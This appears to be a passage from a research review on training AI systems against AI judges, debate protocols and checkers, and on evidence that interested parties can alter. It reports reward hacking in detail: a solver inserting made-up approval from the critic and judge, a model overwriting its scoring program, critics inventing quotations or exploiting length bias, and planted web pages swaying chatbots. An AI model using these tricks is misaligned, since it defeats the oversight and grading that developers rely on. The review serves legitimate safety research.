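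These experiments support the idea that the structure of a checker's errors can matter more than their rate, at least when a model can find and exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report similar results with real checkers. When an AI judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock opening, 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, incomplete code tests that no model learned to exploit raised the training reward by about 8 points and left accuracy on better tests almost unchanged.

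The error rate still matters. In one comparison, training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a model in Gupta and Joshi's review use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. No theory yet predicts how training responds to exploitable errors.

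### Training debaters against a weaker judge

An opponent might expose a false accept before the model is rewarded for it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, tests this idea. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

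Alice solves a mathematics problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and the model is in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. They can reason privately before they write.

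The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that does not change during training. On its own it solved about 67% of the test problems. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge votes eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour. If six of eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

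| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critique | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critique closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but concede that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

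After the peak, Alice's accuracy levelled off when she trained with Bob, but fell without him even as her reward kept rising. This difference matters more than the peak itself because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

The team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Part of this stability could come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But slower training would not obviously explain the higher peak.

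The transcripts show how Alice fooled the judge when she trained alone. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary types letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives right after lunch and got 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. Alice added made-up comments from Bob and the judge saying they had found no errors, and the real judge accepted her solution.

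By 30% through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these habits when she trained against Bob, although she still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed.

Such tricks also seem to transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, accuracy on new problems fell, but much of what Alice had learned about convincing the judge still worked on them. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

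### What eight votes can and cannot remove

Averaging eight votes makes the reward less random. Suppose the judge accepts a particular wrong solution 60% of the time. With one vote, Alice's reward is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging eight independent votes reduces the standard deviation to 0.17.

If a comment such as "The judge is convinced" raises the acceptance rate for the same wrong solution to 90%, Alice gains 0.3 on average, whether the judge votes once or eight times. Extra votes may help her learn the trick, because averaging eight votes reduces the standard deviation of her reward from 0.49 to 0.17, which makes a gain of 0.3 much easier to detect. Bob's critique can remove this kind of error if it draws the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

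### Weaker judges and an extra round

To test whether debate still works with a weaker judge, the team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice quickly learned to exploit this judge. A critique from Bob slowed the decline in her accuracy, and a reply from Alice slowed it further. With both, her accuracy nearly matched what she reached with the stronger judge and one critique. The extra round did not help the stronger judge.

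The debates themselves were less encouraging. With the weaker judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the extra round.

Instructing Alice to give convincing wrong answers made little difference to her final accuracy. Training soon taught her to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem was an easier way to win. One version of Bob's instructions told him to be honest and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because his reward depended only on Alice losing.

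In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for doing that himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

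### Critics who exploit the judge

All the main debate results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for each critique. In early experiments without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge preferred long answers. According to the team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice's accuracy collapsed in these experiments. When Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, her correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward, so she can't learn from it.

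Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit is a crude restriction, because it also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error. A 150-word limit did not entirely remove the problem. Bob still became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

The blog post compares Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie if this improves her answers. This reasoning does not apply when someone relies on the debate's verdict, as the engineer in the billing dispute does.

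A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a less favourable result. A model again learned to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. The critic learned to raise spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable during training.

| | DeepMind experiment | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, limited to 768 tokens of reasoning |
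| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | From an easier set that the model had largely mastered |
| Training | All of the model's parameters, several runs | One random seed |
| Critic | One critique of up to 150 words | One or two longer statements, always including the last word |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held near its peak | Rose |
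| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell as the judge rejected more correct solutions |

In the version with two critiques, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and attack it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer answer. Bob also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment, so speaking last cannot be the whole explanation. The shorter critiques, the stronger judge and the harder problems could each have made a difference, but the experiments do not separate their effects. Replacing Llama with a copy of the Qwen model as judge delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

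The solver improved even though the judge was getting worse. This can happen if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.15. The solver would still learn to produce more correct solutions, although the judge's verdict on any particular solution would be nearly worthless.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no clear benefit from optimising the critic, though it did not train any models. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and many critiques of each solution, then calculated which solutions would win as selection became stricter.

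On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the drop in accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. A reply from the solver helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. The main analysis covers only 28 questions, and selecting among existing answers, unlike training, cannot produce new behavior. A critic may not need training until the solver has learned to get around ordinary objections.

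A protocol with stronger theoretical guarantees can fail in training too. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still report a failure they describe as incentive misalignment.

### From mathematics to outside evidence

None of these debate experiments gave the judge a separate checker. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to find the answer, so a judge that thinks hard enough can in principle settle any dispute about it. But the engineer can't work out which version of pandas the company's servers run just by thinking. DeepMind's results therefore provide little evidence about whether argument alone can settle disputes over facts like this one.

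In another way, the mathematics experiments may be harder than a debate with a checker. DeepMind's judge has to rule on Alice's final answer, which can be correct even when her reasoning is not. If Bob finds a mistake in one step, the judge may still have to solve the problem to decide who should win. When a debate narrows to a leaf claim, the only question is whether that claim is true. A calculator would probably also have helped the Bob who could recognise wrong solutions but could not convince the judge.

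A checker would make some of the debaters' tricks useless. Bold type has no effect on what a sandbox returns, and a tool that verifies quotations would catch those Bob invented. Training would then reward debaters for exploiting the checker's errors, and the single-model experiments are the better guide to this. Suppose Bob starts by raising the empty-list objection in 5% of debates about billing code. The outdated sandbox upholds it every time, while his other objections succeed 20% of the time. He is in the same position as the model rewarded for writing "python", and he will probably learn to raise the objection whenever he can.

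The finding that false rejects mostly delay learning is not very reassuring here, because Qwen could avoid a checker that rejected English by writing in Chinese, but Alice cannot avoid a test that Bob chooses. She can stop writing code that might receive an empty list, or learn to agree with the sandbox.

Nobody has measured how quickly trained debaters find an error like this, or whether an opponent's reply would stop them from exploiting it. Researchers could adapt the method of Egashira and colleagues by planting a known error in a debate's checker, training both sides, and counting how many disputes end at claims the checker misjudges. They would also need to vary how often the error appears in ordinary debates, since a model cannot learn to exploit an error it never encounters.

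## Field reports: evidence that an interested party can alter

A checker can work as designed and still give a wrong verdict because someone with a stake in the answer has changed the evidence it relies on. That person might publish documents for a search tool to find, alter the tests or environment in a sandbox, or write the text that an AI grader reads.

The interested party does not have to be one of the debaters. In the documented web cases, it was usually a government or someone testing the chatbots. But a debater that cannot publish anything can still cite a page that someone else planted.

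### Planted pages on the web

In February 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini repeated claims from a web page that a journalist had deliberately filled with falsehoods, according to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine describes an earlier case, in which researchers published papers on bixonimania, a disease they had made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that blue light caused it.

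Single cases like these don't show how often planted claims get through. Audits of state propaganda measure this, but their results vary widely. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots two ordinary questions about each of ten pro-China falsehoods. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 24% of their answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. The rate was 35% for claims about Taiwan and 20% for claims about the West. Lin and Blachez attribute both gaps to the available sources, since Chinese state media heavily influence Mandarin websites and foreign outlets rarely cover local news in Taiwan. Three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English, so the available sources can't be the whole explanation.

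Chatbots looked better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The US broadcaster and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots clearly rejected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, and some of the remaining answers were partly right. They failed less often than ordinary search results and the AI summaries that some search engines place above those results.

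In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots, several times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the claim, compared with 33% in an earlier NewsGuard report on falsehoods from the same network of sites, known as Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure questions and included in its 33% answers that had labelled the claim as disinformation.

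In their own audit, 34 answers cited the Pravda network, nearly all in response to questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They think these gaps in reliable coverage explain the citations better than a successful campaign to influence AI systems does. This is reassuring for people who ask chatbots ordinary questions, but less so for a judge, because leaf claims are often just as specific and a search on them may well find only what an interested party wrote.

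### What planted passages do to a verdict

None of these audits tested the chatbots before anyone published the falsehoods, so they cannot show how many errors the planted pages caused. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison, using 400 claims about general knowledge, science, climate and health that GPT-4o had judged correctly from five genuine passages. Half of the claims were true. The researchers then added up to five misleading passages per claim to an offline copy of the evidence. The fact-checker read the ten passages that its search ranked highest, so at least half of them were genuine. The table shows how many of the 400 verdicts were the opposite of the truth.

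| Misleading passages per claim | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 191 | 212 |
| 2 | 215 | 219 | 268 |
| 5 | 271 | 250 | 310 |

GPT-4o started with no errors because the team had selected the claims that way, but they did not screen the claims for the other models. Across 11 models, five misleading passages produced the false verdict 75% of the time on average. This figure excludes changes from a correct verdict to "not enough information", so the loss of correct verdicts was probably larger. But these models are now old, and they were given only text, whereas a real fact-checker can also consider who published a page and when.

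With five misleading passages, GPT-4o's J on these claims is at most −0.35. At that level, every extra check in the earlier model would help the liar. This applies only to claims where somebody has planted evidence against the truth, but a debater defending a falsehood would look for such claims.

Wu and colleagues also tested defences. When GPT-4o judged each passage separately and took a majority vote, the share of false verdicts rose from 68% to about 89%. A genuine passage often cannot settle a claim alone, so GPT-4o votes "not enough information", but the team had written every misleading passage to settle the claim. Grouping similar passages before voting reduced the damage but did not prevent it. A fake-news classifier flagged only 53 of 2,000 misleading passages.

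Newer models differ widely in how easily planted pages sway them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) altered up to three of the ten results a search returned to promote a particular product or service. On average, 13 models recommended it 13.4% of the time, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment assumes that the altered pages reach the top of the results, which will often not happen on the real web.

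The models were more likely to give in as the number of different-looking sources grew, but repeating one source made no difference. They apparently treated variety as a sign of independence, although a single party controlled all the sources. Instructions to scrutinise and cross-check sources reduced how often the models gave in, but not to zero.

A party that can only influence the search terms seems to have much less power. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), slanting a fact-checker's search towards support for the claim changed roughly half of the retrieved documents but lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by only four percentage points. The genuine documents mostly led to the same conclusion whichever ones the search picked.

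Altered evidence can also harm a fact-checker earlier, during training. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, added misleading sentences to a fact-checker's training evidence but left the evidence for its test claims untouched. In the worst of 12 configurations, the checker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.28 to 0.15. Their filter caught 70–86% of the misleading sentences, recovered about three-quarters of the loss on that benchmark, and did little harm when the evidence was clean. An older filter caught only 27–38%, though its designers had reported a 94% detection rate against a cruder kind of attack.

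### Tests and text within a model's reach

A sandbox runs whatever tests it receives, so if a model rewrites the tests so that its code passes, the sandbox will correctly report a pass. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small model, could overwrite the program that scored its solutions to coding problems. The model ended up exploiting this access in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

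This kind of tampering can appear late in training. The model's early attempts failed and it went back to solving problems, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. A developer who checked for tampering only at the start of training could easily miss it.

In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests through reinforcement learning alone. When researchers first trained six models on example transcripts, 1.2% of which contained tampering, two of the six began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

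AI graders are even more exposed to altered evidence, because in a debate they read mostly what the debaters have written. When DeepMind trained Alice without a critic, she exploited this by inserting made-up approval from Bob and the judge. Wording alone can also affect the grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers trained a model against a grader of individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

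A neutral model could therefore restate each claim before the grader reads it. But the model may distort the claim, as the software in Maiorino's pilot did.

### What an opponent can repair

Suppose Bob cites three blog posts stating that pandas 0.22 returns NaN for an empty list. The search tool found real pages and quoted them accurately. Alice can object that none of them comes from the pandas project and that all three appeared last week. She can also quote the release notes, which give 0. The engineer now has conflicting sources and needs to check something that neither the bloggers nor the debaters control, such as the project's website or the company's servers.

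More searching may not reveal that a piece of evidence is fake. When NPR's testers asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. An opponent in a debate could point this out, but a judge who searched for the story would find more copies of it. A judge who looked in the magazine's archive would find no such story, but would learn only that this piece of evidence was worthless and would still need other evidence to decide whether the claim was true.

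A conflicting source does not always correct the verdict. The fact-checkers that Wu and colleagues tested had at least five genuine passages and still made errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots gave misinformation both before and after it published corrections.

Convincing the judge that a source is unreliable may not be enough either. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that AI models in simulated tasks sometimes acted on false notices they had explicitly said they distrusted. Warning the models beforehand only partly protected them.

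Longer debates can lower accuracy when the evidence is misleading. *When to Trust Context* (2025) tested debates about whether to rely on a supplied text. When the debates went from one round to five, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70% to 96% if the text was correct, but fell from 57% to 45% if it was misleading. Speaking order also matters, at least among cooperating agents. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a group adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 0–17% of cases when that agent spoke first and 24–62% when it spoke last.

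None of these experiments had two opposing debaters contest an altered source before a judge who could order a second check, so it is unknown how many of the errors an opponent would correct. The same is true of sandboxes, because the models that overwrote their tests had no opponent inspecting the files.

Dishonest debaters can challenge sources too. Bob could claim that the genuine release notes are forged, and a suspicious judge might believe him. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product in the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, but it rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate framework for AI agents, in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. In a zero-sum debate, rejecting a good source rewards the debater who attacked it. A challenge should therefore lead to another check instead of automatically removing the source, so every challenge uses some of the checking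 budget.

### Keeping the debaters away from the inputs

If the judge finalizes the set of sources before the debate, nobody can add a page written to support an argument already under way. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses this kind of design, selecting supporting and refuting articles before the opening statements. This design protects the judge only if nobody planted anything among the sources earlier. It also prevents honest debaters from introducing a decisive document that the sources don't include.

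Blocking known propaganda sites takes less work, but the block is easy to get around. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025, it began citing the same network's posts on a Russian social media platform.

For code, the judge can use tests that neither debater wrote. This assumes that the tests' author knows what the program should do, but the AIs whose tests rejected correct fixes often didn't. An outside author might also not think to test an empty list. The engineer could let Bob propose the input, since he knows where the program is weak, and have someone independent decide the right output.

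Isolated execution prevents the debaters from changing the tests or the scoring program. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of AI agents in which better-protected graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks completed. In the billing dispute, the engineer would also have to take the list of libraries from the servers instead of from Alice's files. Isolation does not correct an environment that was wrong from the start, like the outdated sandbox.

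A second checker helps if it draws on different inputs. Suppose an interested party can corrupt a search tool's evidence in 20% of disputes. If the second checker is another model reading the same web pages, the party may still corrupt the evidence for both checkers in nearly 20%. If the second checker queries the servers instead, and the party can independently corrupt those results in 20% of disputes, it can corrupt the evidence for both in only 4%.

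Requiring both checkers to agree means that more true claims are rejected, even when nobody interferes. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and their errors are independent, together they reject 19%. Pavlíček and colleagues saw a similar loss with their fact-checker's safeguards, which removed more correct verdicts than they added for seven of the ten AI judges tested.

Audits with known answers can reveal that someone is influencing a checker, but only if they include the kind of claim that person targets. In a separate test on general-knowledge claims, Wu and colleagues found that misleading passages succeeded 52% of the time when GPT-4o had been right both with and without a search, and 98% of the time when it had answered "not enough information" both times. Auditors tend to know the answers to well-documented claims, so their results will probably be too reassuring. They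 could instead use facts they can check directly but that no website covers, such as which version of pandas runs on the company's servers.
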